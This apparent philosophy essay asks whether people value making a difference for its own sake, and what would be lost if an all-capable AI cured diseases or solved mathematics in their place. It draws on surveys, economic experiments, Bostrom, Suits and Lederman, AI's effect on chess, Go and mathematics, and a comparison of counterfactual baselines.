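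Rowland's survey shows that people's choices also depend heavily on how much pleasure the machine offers. In Weijers's story, Boris would be far happier in the machine, so a student who believed that reality has value for its own sake could still choose the machine for him if she thought the extra pleasure was worth more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The encyclopedia objects that he gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection and asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. He also points out that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers.

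This answers the objection only in part. Someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure counts still has a reason to choose reality when she gives up no pleasure by doing so, in case she is wrong. So Rowland's result shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but not how much they value it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt. They think people favour the real life partly because it does some good for others, which is a moral consideration and not a judgement about what is good for the person living it. This doubt matters even more in the debate about efficacy, because we want to know whether people care about their own part or only about those who benefit from it. The result machine would separate the two, because the beneficiaries get the same help whether it comes from the person or the machine.

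We can also reverse the result machine case, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. The man in sunglasses tells Mara that a result machine has been producing all her successes for the past 20 years. Her laboratory work had no effect, although it would have had the same effects if the machine hadn't produced them first. He offers to switch the machine off, so that her future results will be the same but will come from her. Status quo bias would lead her to leave it on. If most people would have it switched off, that would be better evidence that they want efficacy than any number of refusals to enter the experience machine, though it would still leave open whether they cared about causing, achieving or making a difference.

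One survey result suggests that attachment to the status quo has limits. Mousa (2024), in *'Experience machines'*, describes a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who offered people two pills as well as Nozick's machine. About 70% refused the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences while they stayed in the world. 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities without changing how they perceived reality, even though becoming much more capable is a big change. They may have liked the ability pill because it leaves them to act for themselves, but they may equally have liked the better results they would get, so the survey doesn't show whether they value efficacy for its own sake.

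### Whether a useful drive has passed for a value

Another objection, the *debunking argument*, is about where people's desire for their actions to count came from. For almost all of human history, people who could affect what happened around them got more food, safety and help than people who couldn't, so we would expect evolution and upbringing to give us a drive to control things, whether or not control is worth anything in itself. On this view, Mara dislikes the result machine because she still has that drive where it no longer does her any good, like someone who grew up hungry and still hoards tins of soup after becoming rich.

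Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) uses an argument of this type to defend hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. On his view, the refusal comes from the pursuit of pleasure, even though it looks like evidence against hedonism. Hewitt (2009) argues more modestly that we shouldn't assume our reactions to thought experiments track what is valuable for its own sake, because they come before reflection and we can't see what produced them.

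The encyclopedia replies to Silverstein that most people who consider the machine choose the less pleasant option, so he has to explain their choice by unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. It accepts a weaker version of his claim, that some people refuse partly because the thought of plugging in distresses them. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the version of the argument about control. That version requires only that people now mistake a once-useful drive for a value, not that they have a hidden desire for pleasure.

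The best answer to this objection is that many things people value for their own sake began as useful drives. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children, because those parents left more descendants. A father who learns this doesn't conclude that he cares about his daughter only as a way of spreading his genes. If he found out that she would never have children, he would care about her just as much. Curiosity and friendship probably have similar histories. So how a desire began doesn't settle whether we now want something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

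This answer removes an objection to step 1 but gives us no evidence that step 1 is true. The craving for sugar and the wish for revenge also began as useful drives, and many people who have them would rather be without them. The father differs because he stands by his love even when he knows its history and its original function has become irrelevant. We would also have to ask whether Mara would still want a part in finding the cure if she knew where the wish came from and knew that she would never again lack anything that control could bring her. Probably some people would and others wouldn't, and the outcome of CEV depends greatly on which of them humanity would resemble after thinking the matter through.

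The strength of the debunking argument also depends on which claim it is used against. The claim that people value making a difference requires only that they want it for its own sake, however they came to want it. A stronger claim, like Nozick's about contact with reality, is that making a difference improves people's lives whether they want it or not. Our main evidence for that claim is how we react to imaginary machines, and the reaction is poor evidence if an old drive would have produced it whether or not the claim was true.

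### What people pay to keep control

People lose nothing by refusing an imaginary machine, so economists have measured how much real money people will give up for control. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, 2014) reports one such experiment. It pairs a principal, who starts with the right to decide, with an agent, to whom she may give that right. Whoever has the right chooses one of two projects and picks a number that represents effort. A higher number costs more money and makes the project more likely to succeed. One project pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more, so each would like to be the one who chooses.

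The principal first states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away, and each option amounts to a gamble with known chances and payments. In a separate part of the experiment, the economists offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and measured the certain sum she considered equal in value to each. If she had cared only about money, the two sums would have been the same. On average, the gamble that came from giving the decision away was worth 16.7% more. Principals had therefore kept the decision until giving it up was worth clearly more money, and the gap measures how much they were willing to lose to keep it.

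The experiment is mainly evidence about deciding for oneself, but it also bears on making a difference, since a principal who kept the decision determined which project went ahead. It has little to do with achievement, because picking a number isn't difficult. In the paper, "intrinsic" means that the value goes beyond the money at stake, which is a weaker claim than that the principals valued control for its own sake. They may have enjoyed being in charge, or kept control out of habit, because it is usually wise not to leave your interests to a stranger. They may also have disliked depending on someone who wanted a different outcome, and that reason wouldn't apply to an AI that wanted the same outcome they did.

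David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler came closer to testing whether people value efficacy in *The Control Premium*, also published in 2014. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated how likely each was to do so. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to have the payment depend on their own answer.

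Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the comparison already takes people's own estimates into account, inflated or not. The value of deciding can't easily explain it either, because participants decided whom to bet on in either case. The two bets differed only in whose answer would produce the money. The result therefore bears on causing, achieving and making a difference, but betting on yourself involves all three, so we can't say which one people paid for. Enjoyment could also explain the result, because winning with your own answer is more fun than winning with somebody else's, and people may well pay for that.

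To keep control, participants gave up a modest share of a small sum, and only their own money. Neither experiment suggests that people would keep control if patients would die as a result. A person could have the preference that Owens and his colleagues measured and still let the AI take over work on the disease without hesitating.

### Animals that work for free food

Some animals will work for food when they could have the same food free, a behaviour psychologists call *contrafreeloading*. Glen Jensen named it in 1963 after an experiment with about 200 rats that had learned to press a bar for pellets. When he put a dish of free pellets in the cage, most of the rats kept pressing the bar for part of their food. Allen Neuringer reported similar behaviour in rats and pigeons in 1969.

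Cats are the best-known exception. In 1971 Kenneth Koffer and Grant Coulson gave six laboratory cats a choice between free food and food they had to work for, and found that they preferred the free food. Fifty years later, Mikel Delgado, Brandon Han and Melissa Bain tested 17 pet cats at home, in case the laboratory setting had affected the result. Each cat had ten half-hour sessions with food in both an open tray and a puzzle it had to work at. On the whole, the cats ate more from the tray and usually went to it first.

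A rat with a full dish beside it causes pellets to drop when it presses, but this makes no difference to whether it eats. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the wish for efficacy runs deep. If the behaviour reveals a value at all, it is the value of causing something, or perhaps of achieving it. That would count slightly against step 2, because the rats go on working after the work has become unnecessary.

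The behaviour also has good explanations that involve no such value. Jensen's rats pressed more if they had earned more pellets by pressing before the test, as we would expect if pressing were a habit. Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus reviewed the experiments in 1997 and explained contrafreeloading as a way of gathering information. An animal that keeps checking an uncertain source of food will know what to do if the free supply runs out. Their explanation fits the finding that hungry animals do it less. It also makes the rats a good example for the debunking argument, since what looks like a taste for work may be a way of preparing for the loss of free food. Rats can't tell us whether they would keep that taste if they no longer needed to prepare.

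### Handing tasks to an AI

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers in the United States about 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated how pointless each task felt using five statements, one of which is close to the definition of difference-making: "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." They also rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely. For each standard deviation increase in pointlessness, the wish to hand the task over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. The tasks that felt least pointless often involved making decisions and had concrete effects.

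This is roughly what we would expect if people want to keep the work in which they make a difference. But we don't know how much making a difference mattered by itself, because the answers to the five statements were so closely related that the researchers combined them into a single score, and another of the statements was about being embarrassed to explain the task to an outsider. The tasks that felt most pointless also tended to be routine and repetitive, so boredom could explain much of the result. Workers also thought the less pointless tasks needed more of their own involvement to go well, which is an instrumental reason for keeping them. Finally, the study covers only what people want before an AI does the work, so we don't know how they would feel afterwards about a result it produced.

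### A test for difference-making

An experiment on step 1 would have to keep the work and its results the same and vary only what would have happened without the person. Suppose a food bank offers volunteers a choice of two shifts. If the volunteers stayed home, nobody would pack the parcels on the first shift, while on the second a paid crew would pack the same parcels by the same evening. The packing is equally hard on both shifts, and the volunteers know that they will finish it and the families will get their food either way. Anyone who gives up something, such as a free lunch, to get the first shift apparently cares about making a difference and not only about causing or achieving.

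A third shift could test the wish to be needed. A crew in the next room could do the whole job, but will not do any of it even if the volunteers leave. If what matters is making a difference, this shift is as good as the one with no crew.

Even these choices would not quite isolate final value, because volunteers may expect to feel prouder on the shift where everything depends on them. The food bank could reduce this problem by asking volunteers, after they choose a shift, whether they would keep their choice if they were sure to feel equally proud on either one. That question is again about an imaginary case, so the answers would have all the errors that the surveys found. But packing parcels is much easier to imagine than life in a tank, and it doesn't require leaving one's family.

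## What is lost if the AI does everything

If the AI acts, the cure arrives tomorrow. Mara's research would have brought it five years sooner than anyone else's, saving 5,000 people. The AI saves those 5,000 and also the 10,000 who would have died while she was still working. Whatever Mara loses, it is hard to argue that 10,000 people should die so that she can keep it. It is more useful to ask what would be left for people like her to do, and whether it would be enough.

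### Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well. He calls the resulting loss of paid work *shallow redundancy* because people without jobs still do many things for practical reasons, such as running to stay fit and studying to learn. According to a review by Hammerton (2024), Bostrom thinks a society could cope with the loss of jobs by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation.

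Under *deep redundancy*, people also lose the practical reasons for doing things themselves. Tiny robots could condition your body while you slept, so you wouldn't need to run. An AI could edit your brain to add a language, so you wouldn't need to study it. An AI that knew your tastes could pick clothes you would like better than those you would choose yourself, so shopping would be pointless unless you enjoyed it. Bostrom extends this to bringing up children. As Lederman retells the argument, a robot could teach a child to read without ever losing patience, so a parent who sometimes snaps at her child would be selfish to insist on teaching the child herself.

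In each of these examples, someone does an activity to get a result, the AI supplies a better result without the activity, and her only remaining reason to do it is that she enjoys it or values it for itself. This is convincing about fitness, because a healthy heart is just as good however you came by it, but less convincing about parenting. A boy might learn to read faster from a robot and still want his mother to read to him at bedtime. Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is right about parents either. He points out that much of the care people give each other is small-scale, unlike curing a fatal disease, so the good of helping may outweigh the harm of doing it less well than an AI would.

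In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander presents Bostrom's answer as a series of pastimes for people who are increasingly hard to satisfy. Someone who wants only to feel happy could have permanent bliss. If that seems like cheating, she could spend her time appreciating art, with a brain improved for it. If she wants a risk of failure, she could climb Everest without a machine's help. An AI could also design engaging tasks for her, which Bostrom calls *artificial purpose*.

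Many people would enjoy such a life, but someone who wants important outcomes to depend on her would still be missing something. Bostrom considers a similar objection, based on the work of Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who studies meaning in life. According to Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would fail this test. He replies that a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good around her is also directed towards it, and asks why that isn't enough. This is a reasonable question about meaning, but it doesn't help Mara, because she wanted the cure to depend on what she did, and she could admire the AI's cure without doing anything.

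Bostrom also suggests that the pleasures of deep utopia might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we can't tell whether the pleasures would be enough. Hammerton is right, but step 4 can be true either way, since people can lose something valuable even if they get something better in return.

### Purposes that other people provide

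For people who insist on making a difference, Bostrom looks to purposes that other people can give them. In Alexander's version of the idea, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then makes a difference to the person who pledged, who has also made a difference by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, in which someone competes for a community that cares about the result. For someone who won't accept a purpose invented for their benefit, the best alternative Alexander finds in the book is ritual and remembrance. A robot can't go to church for you, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

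The pledge seems artificial because the sadness exists only to give the climber something to do. But people often want things from a particular person for reasons of their own. Suppose a grandmother asks her grandson to knit her a scarf. An AI could make a better scarf, but it couldn't make one that he had knitted. If she wants one knitted by him, he is needed, because only he can provide it. If she asked only so that he would feel useful, he may well feel foolish when he finds out.

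Some outcomes require a particular person to bring them about, such as an apology, a visit from an old friend or a promise that someone keeps. However capable an AI is, it can't supply these in that person's place.

Unfortunately for Mara, people want most of the outcomes that medicine and science aim at regardless of who achieves them. Her patients want to recover and don't mind who cures them. Personal purposes also last only as long as people keep wanting things from each other. If the grandmother came to prefer an AI's conversation to her grandson's, he would lose one of his purposes.

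### The Culture and Aslan

The citizens of the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's novels, have a version of Mara's problem. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Amputation of Destiny*, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within except "the urge not to feel useless". So its people seek out less advanced civilisations and interfere in their history to try to improve it.

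Yudkowsky thinks good works can't satisfy the humans' need to be needed, because the superintelligent Minds could do them better and faster. He adds that preventing suffering couldn't give life a lasting meaning anyway, because you rescue people as fast as you can and then the work is finished.

That last point applies to Mara even if nobody builds an AI. Once she has cured the disease, nobody will be needed to cure it again, and the next researcher has to find another disease. Anyone who wants to be needed in this way wants something that her own success ends. An AI that could do everything would end it for everyone at once, including people who had not yet had a chance to be needed.

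Yudkowsky finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children join the talking lion Aslan in a war against the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her. He gathered the army before the children arrived, and Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why Aslan needs their help. Yudkowsky says the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children lead the army. He then asks his readers whether they wouldn't rather have the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without the Minds.

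This is a good question because it keeps the benefits the same, as Nozick did with his result machine. But removing the Minds would change at least two things. People would do the important work, and they would be the cleverest beings around. Someone who says yes may therefore want to be useful or may only want to be the best. Yudkowsky says that far greater minds than his probably exist elsewhere in the universe, and that this gives people no new reason to despair. He objects to having them on the same playing field, which fits a wish to be useful slightly better than a wish to be the best.

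Some of his readers doubted that the humans were useless. One cited *comparative advantage*, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, and argued that the Minds should likewise leave some of the work to humans. Another replied that the principle fails when both sides draw on the same resources. If the same matter and energy can support either a human who makes one widget or a Mind that makes a thousand, it is wasteful to use them on the human. This reply seems right, so people would keep productive jobs only if the Minds gave up some output to let them. Such a job is closer to the pledge about Everest than to Mara's research.

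### Suits's utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a world in which computers give people any material good they wish for and already hold the answer to every scientific question. John Striver wants to build houses there, although he could have one by wishing for it, and William Seeker wants to do science, although he could look up the answers. Suits says Striver can still build the houses himself, and Seeker can investigate without looking up the answers, like someone who does a crossword without turning to the solution. Because they choose obstacles they could avoid, they are now playing games by Suits's definition, and he argues that games are what people would do in utopia.

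Suits also imagined how his utopia might end. People like Striver and Seeker come to think that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are more valuable than the computers' houses and that scientists need to solve the old problems again. They want to make a difference so badly that they deceive themselves into believing they do, and eventually they ban the computers, which makes the belief true.

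Yudkowsky has the same complaint about the Culture's games, which are extremely complicated but lack "enduring consequences, woven into the story of your life". Yet games can have serious consequences. Lederman counts the race to the South Pole as an artificial project, because nobody needed anyone to stand there. Robert Falcon Scott arrived in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and died on the way home. A more accurate complaint would be that nobody outside the game benefits when a player reaches the goal. The goal matters to the players and their supporters, but in a different way from a cure for a disease.

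Alexander also doubts whether sport would survive. A weightlifter's results depend on biology and training. If scientists fully understood both, a computer could predict how much anyone would lift after a year, and the winner would be whoever never missed a session. If people could also redesign their bodies, whoever had the best-built body would win. On Bradford's account, lifting the weight would still be an achievement, because knowing the result in advance doesn't make the weight easier to lift. But people may not want to spend a year on a contest whose result they already know.

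### The achievement gap

The people discussed so far have stopped working or taken up a game, but an AI can also affect achievement while people keep their jobs. Writers on AI ethics often discuss *responsibility gaps*, in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe the reverse, an *achievement gap*, in which an AI helps to produce something good and no person can fairly take the credit. They think achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, so they expect these gaps to make many jobs less meaningful.

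Suppose Mara keeps her job, but the AI finds the molecule while she approves its plans and signs the forms. She still helps cause the cure, and she may even be needed if the law requires a human signature. But the AI did the difficult part, so she has achieved very little.

Although a faster machine can't cancel an achievement, it can take over the work in which Mara would have achieved something. Since she can't in good conscience keep patients waiting, her best chance of achieving something difficult is in work that nobody urgently needs done.

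### Being first

Lederman's essay starts from the worry that discoveries are a scarce resource, since nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. If machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer devote their lives to making them. He came to reject this argument because he decided that a discovery matters for its consequences, not for who made it first, as his example of Fleming and the alien was meant to show.

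But unlike the alien, an AI that acts also brings about the consequences, so by Lederman's own standard it takes away what made Fleming's life so good. He knows this, which is why he goes on to discuss the loss of service.

To understand that loss, Lederman looks for similar ones. William Shanks, a nineteenth-century mathematician, calculated π to 707 places by hand and got nearly 200 of the final digits wrong. He also spent years on a table that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't miss calculation by hand. He thinks a better comparison is the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects, which have words for each way of preparing a chestnut, are dying out. The old people grieve for their former way of life but don't want it back, because they couldn't be sure of a meal then.

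Lederman concludes that he can reasonably grieve the loss of needed work while believing that the world would be better without it. He thinks his generation would suffer most, because their culture taught them to be proud of being useful, but he expects their children to adapt. If he is right, step 1 may be true of many people alive today but not of their grandchildren.

He also names two things people would still have left to do. One is understanding, since some truths are good for a person to grasp no matter who found them first. He admits that this doesn't console him much, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not just acquire it. The other is forming one's own character, which he thinks no machine can take over.

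### Chess and Go

Chess players already live with machines that play better than they can, and the game has stayed popular. According to Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), players train with the programs that beat them, use them to re-examine old theory, and hold new kinds of competition with varying amounts of machine help. But Lederman's reader Jason Polak thinks computers have made the world championship so technical that it is less interesting, and that this is why some players have turned to a variant called Fischer random chess.

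Go is a more recent example. Lee Sedol lost four of his five games against AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. Lederman quotes him as saying that losing to AI "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing". He kept playing for more than three years after the match, so he may also have had other reasons to retire.

The professional Go players who carried on got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. After such programs appeared, the quality of human moves rose significantly. Players also tried more new moves, and these became more closely associated with good play. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to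 break with tradition.

The study is good evidence that people don't stop trying once a machine can beat them. It is weaker evidence that they achieve more, because some of the improvement may come from memorising moves that a program found. It also measures how well professionals play, not whether they find playing as worthwhile as they used to.

We can learn little about making a difference from chess and Go, because nobody outside the game relied on Lee's moves. Mara would lose the reliance of others, which Lee never had as a player.

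### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test, because other people use the results and mathematicians care about settling questions that nobody has settled. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of an AI working alone. But by September, OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced the release of many more results.

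The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

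A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its mathematics manuscripts the day after it released them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

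A proof that passes the computer's check can prove the wrong statement. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which concerns whole numbers greater than zero. If an AI mistakenly allowed zero, it could produce a formally correct proof that the theorem is false. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant.

The release upset many people before anyone could have checked all of it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said it had "annihilated" his field. It adds that some young researchers now wonder whether they have a future in the subject. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions Jake Boggan, who had worked for 24 years on a conjecture that the model has reportedly proved. Others were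 delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the day marked the start of a new era.

If the report about Boggan is accurate, he is in much the same position as Suits's William Seeker. He could ignore the model's proof and finish his own, which would be just as difficult and, on Bradford's account, just as much of an achievement. But his proof would no longer settle the question, and someone who has spent 24 years trying to settle it could reasonably mind.

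Klainerman is more hopeful, because he thinks proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and Abel's original proof is now almost forgotten. If machines did the proving, people could concentrate on theories like Galois's and on choosing which questions matter. Klowden and Tao see a similar role for people. They warn that an AI trained only to be correct might write "odorless" proofs, which are valid but give readers little insight.

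Klainerman's hope depends on the AI having limits, though. He doubts that machines will invent new concepts, and says that people who worry about being surpassed at everything have accepted a premise he rejects. An AI that could do everything would have no such limits. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects that within a few years AI will produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such confident predictions irresponsible, but if this one comes true, people will have lost the part of mathematics he wanted to keep for them.

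AI may even be taking over the choice of questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested the model had generated some of the questions in the release, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

### Somewhere else to go

When machines overtook people at chess, Go or mathematics, those people still had other things to do that mattered to somebody. A chess player may have patients to treat or children to bring up. Mathematicians in October 2026 had errors to find, students to teach and thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. We can learn from them how people cope when a machine overtakes them at one activity, but not how they would cope if it overtook them at everything.

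Alex Fischer, a physicist who commented on Lederman's essay, explores deep caves as a hobby because he thinks they are the last places where people can still go and map something unknown. If AI makes him useless as a physicist, he plans to explore caves as his life's purpose. But once robots can do that too, he says, he will have nothing left to do.

The popularity of chess is also weak evidence that machines have done no harm. Many people play for fun and never hoped to find a move that no one else could, and the game's popularity doesn't show how many others gave it up, or never took it seriously, because of the machines. Lee's retirement is weak evidence that machines have done harm, since he is only one person and, as a former champion, not a typical player.

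Retired people may be a better guide to life without needed work. Hyman Rosen, another of Lederman's readers, wrote after more than four years of retirement that he looks for low-key entertainment instead of meaning and is happy with it, although people had told him he wouldn't be. If he is right about himself, not everyone has to be needed to be happy. But unlike people born under deep redundancy, he had a working life before he retired, and he lives in a world that other people still keep running.

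### Which senses of mattering survive

With an AI that acts, Mara is no longer needed to cure anyone, and nothing she does in the laboratory makes a difference to whether her patients live. She doesn't cause the cure either, unless the AI acts because she asked it to. In that case her request is one of the causes, but anybody could have made it. She can still cause small things the AI leaves to her, as when she makes her own breakfast. She can also be needed and make a difference when someone wants something from her in particular.

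Achievement would be much less affected. Chess and Go players kept doing difficult things competently after machines overtook them, and Mara could too. But if Hurka is right that achieving a good goal has extra value, she could rarely have that value on a large scale, because the AI would already have reached the important goals. The goals left to her would matter little to anyone else.

She could also still decide what to learn, whom to live with and what kind of person to become, but her choices about the wider world would matter less. If she and her colleagues disagreed about which of two diseases to work on, the choice would hardly matter, because the AI would cure both.

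So for an AI that acts, step 4 is largely correct about people who want to make a difference to strangers' lives or to what humanity knows. They could still make a difference to their friends and families, and for some of them that may be enough. It probably isn't enough for someone like Mara, who already makes that difference and also wants the cure to depend on her.

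## What is lost if the AI could do everything and never acts

If the AI acts, it cures Mara's patients before she can, so she no longer makes a difference. Step 3 is the stronger claim that no human action is needed wherever an all-capable AI exists, even if it never acts. If that is right, people can't protect the value of what they do by leaving the AI idle. Mara's case has definite numbers, so we can test the claim by counting the people whose lives depend on her.

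### Counting lives

The disease kills 1,000 people a year, so Mara saves 1,000 people for each year she brings the cure forward. To work out the total, we need the year the cure comes and the year it would have come if she had stayed at home.

| The AI | Cure with Mara | Cure without Mara | Lives that depend on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5,000 |
| Acts at once | Tomorrow | Tomorrow | 0 |
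| Backstop that acts in year 12 if there is still no cure | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2,000 |
| Acts on request | Year 10 | Year 10 (80% chance) or year 15 (20% chance) | 1,000 expected |
| Unused | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5,000 |

For the AI that acts on request, suppose nobody asks for its help while Mara is making progress. If she had stayed at home, there would have been an 80% chance that somebody would ask in year 10. Her absence would have caused no deaths if somebody asked and 5,000 if nobody did, so the expected number is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000.

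The same things happen in every row except where the AI acts at once. Mara works for ten years and finds the cure without help from any machine. The backstop, the AI on request and the unused AI are also equally capable. They differ only in what they would have done if Mara had not found the cure, and this changes how many lives depend on her.

We can check this by changing the backstop's date. If its designers set it to act in year 11, Mara saves 1,000 people, and if they set it for year 14, she saves 4,000. If they set it for year 15 or later, she saves 5,000, the same number as if nobody had built the AI, because other researchers would have found the cure by year 15 anyway. An AI that never acts is like a backstop whose date never comes. So if "needed" means that the outcome would have been absent, later or worse without her, step 3 is false. The AI's readiness to act reduces the difference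 Mara makes, but its capability alone does not.

Suppose the AI is a backstop that steps in as soon as Mara gives up. She would then help her patients most by quitting, because the designers have made the AI wait for failure. If she resigns on her first day, the cure arrives the next day instead of in year 10, and 10,000 people live who would otherwise have died.

In practice, nobody could be certain that an AI that could do everything would never act. But this doubt reduces the difference Mara can expect to make only in proportion to the chance that the AI would have acted without her. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it would have supplied the cure in year 10 anyway, she can still expect to save 4,500 people.

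### Two baselines

A defender of step 3 will say that the table uses the wrong comparison. The table uses a *default baseline*, which is what would have happened if Mara had stayed at home and everyone else, including the AI, had acted as they were going to. The defender uses a *best-use baseline*, which is the best use anyone could have made of the available means. The AI could have supplied the cure in a day, so by that standard Mara adds nothing. Strictly, her score is minus 10,000, because that many people die during her research, although they die because the AI stays idle and not because she is working.

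The two sides agree about what happens and what would have happened without Mara, but they disagree about which comparison determines whether her work matters. Counting more carefully therefore won't settle the dispute.

The best-use baseline fits some cases well. Suppose a village council keeps a working water pump locked, so a woman walks two hours a day to fetch water from the river. Her children would go thirsty if she stopped, so by the default baseline she makes a great difference. Yet most people would call the walk a waste of her time, and she would probably agree. We judge spending in the same way. A charity that saves one person with money that could have saved a hundred earns little praise, even if that person would have died without its help.

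But the charity could have spent the money better itself, while the woman can't open the pump. She has to choose between carrying water and letting her children go thirsty, and a pump the council refuses to unlock is no more use to her than one in another country. When we call her walk a waste, we are criticising the council, and it would be absurd to tell her that the water she carries doesn't matter.

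So the best-use baseline is right for people who can use the means. If Mara can ask the AI for the cure, she is in the charity's position, and ten years of research would be a terrible choice. If the AI never acts, whatever happens, she is in the woman's position. People may have a serious complaint against whoever decided to leave the AI idle while patients died, but that doesn't make Mara's contribution any smaller.

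The defender can try a case in which someone withholds help on purpose. A girl falls into a swimming pool. Her father, a strong swimmer, stays at the edge so that her brother can have the experience of rescuing her. The boy really does save his sister, because his father had resolved not to move. When the boy finds out why his father stayed there, he may still feel that the rescue was a sham.

He probably would, but because his father arranged the rescue, not because somebody else could have done it. Suppose instead that the father is away, and a stranger who could easily have reached the girl is reading a book and doesn't notice her. Someone else could still have saved her, but the boy can be just as proud of doing it. If people left an AI idle to give Mara something to do, she could resent that too, but she would be objecting to their reason for leaving it idle.

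The default baseline also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a technician changes the backstop's date from year 15 to year 10. Mara never hears about it, the AI never acts, and the cure arrives at the same time as it would have without the change. The default baseline implies that the technician has reduced the number of people she saves from 5,000 to none. It seems odd that the worth of ten years' work could depend on a setting that never takes effect. The defender will also ask why a capability that nobody uses can't matter if such a setting can matter so much.

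The setting, rather than the AI's capability alone, determines what would have happened to the patients if Mara had fallen ill. Similarly, a trapeze artist's family cares whether there is a net under her, even if she never falls, but a net folded up in a lorry outside doesn't comfort them. If it still seems odd that Mara should care about the setting for her own sake, that is a reason to doubt step 1, which says that people want to make a difference apart from what happens to the patients. It is not a reason to switch to the best-use baseline, because that makes the value of her work depend on facts even further removed from it than the setting is.

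### The AI that nobody has built

The best-use baseline also needs some limit on what counts as available. Even without AI, governments could have moved money from sports stadiums to medical research and had the cure in year 8 without Mara, though they were never going to do this. If we compare her with the best use of the world's money and talent, she adds nothing, and neither does almost anybody else, so an AI would have very little to take away.

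The defender might therefore count only machines that could do the job themselves, and leave out everything people could have done with more money or better sense. To see whether this helps, imagine five situations in which everybody has firmly decided to go no further.

- The AI is running, but it will never act.
- Its owners have switched it off, and they could switch it on in a minute.
- Its parts are in crates, and engineers could put them together in a month.
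- Only the plans exist, and building the machine would take three years.
- There are no plans, but engineers could design and build the machine within eight years if governments paid them.

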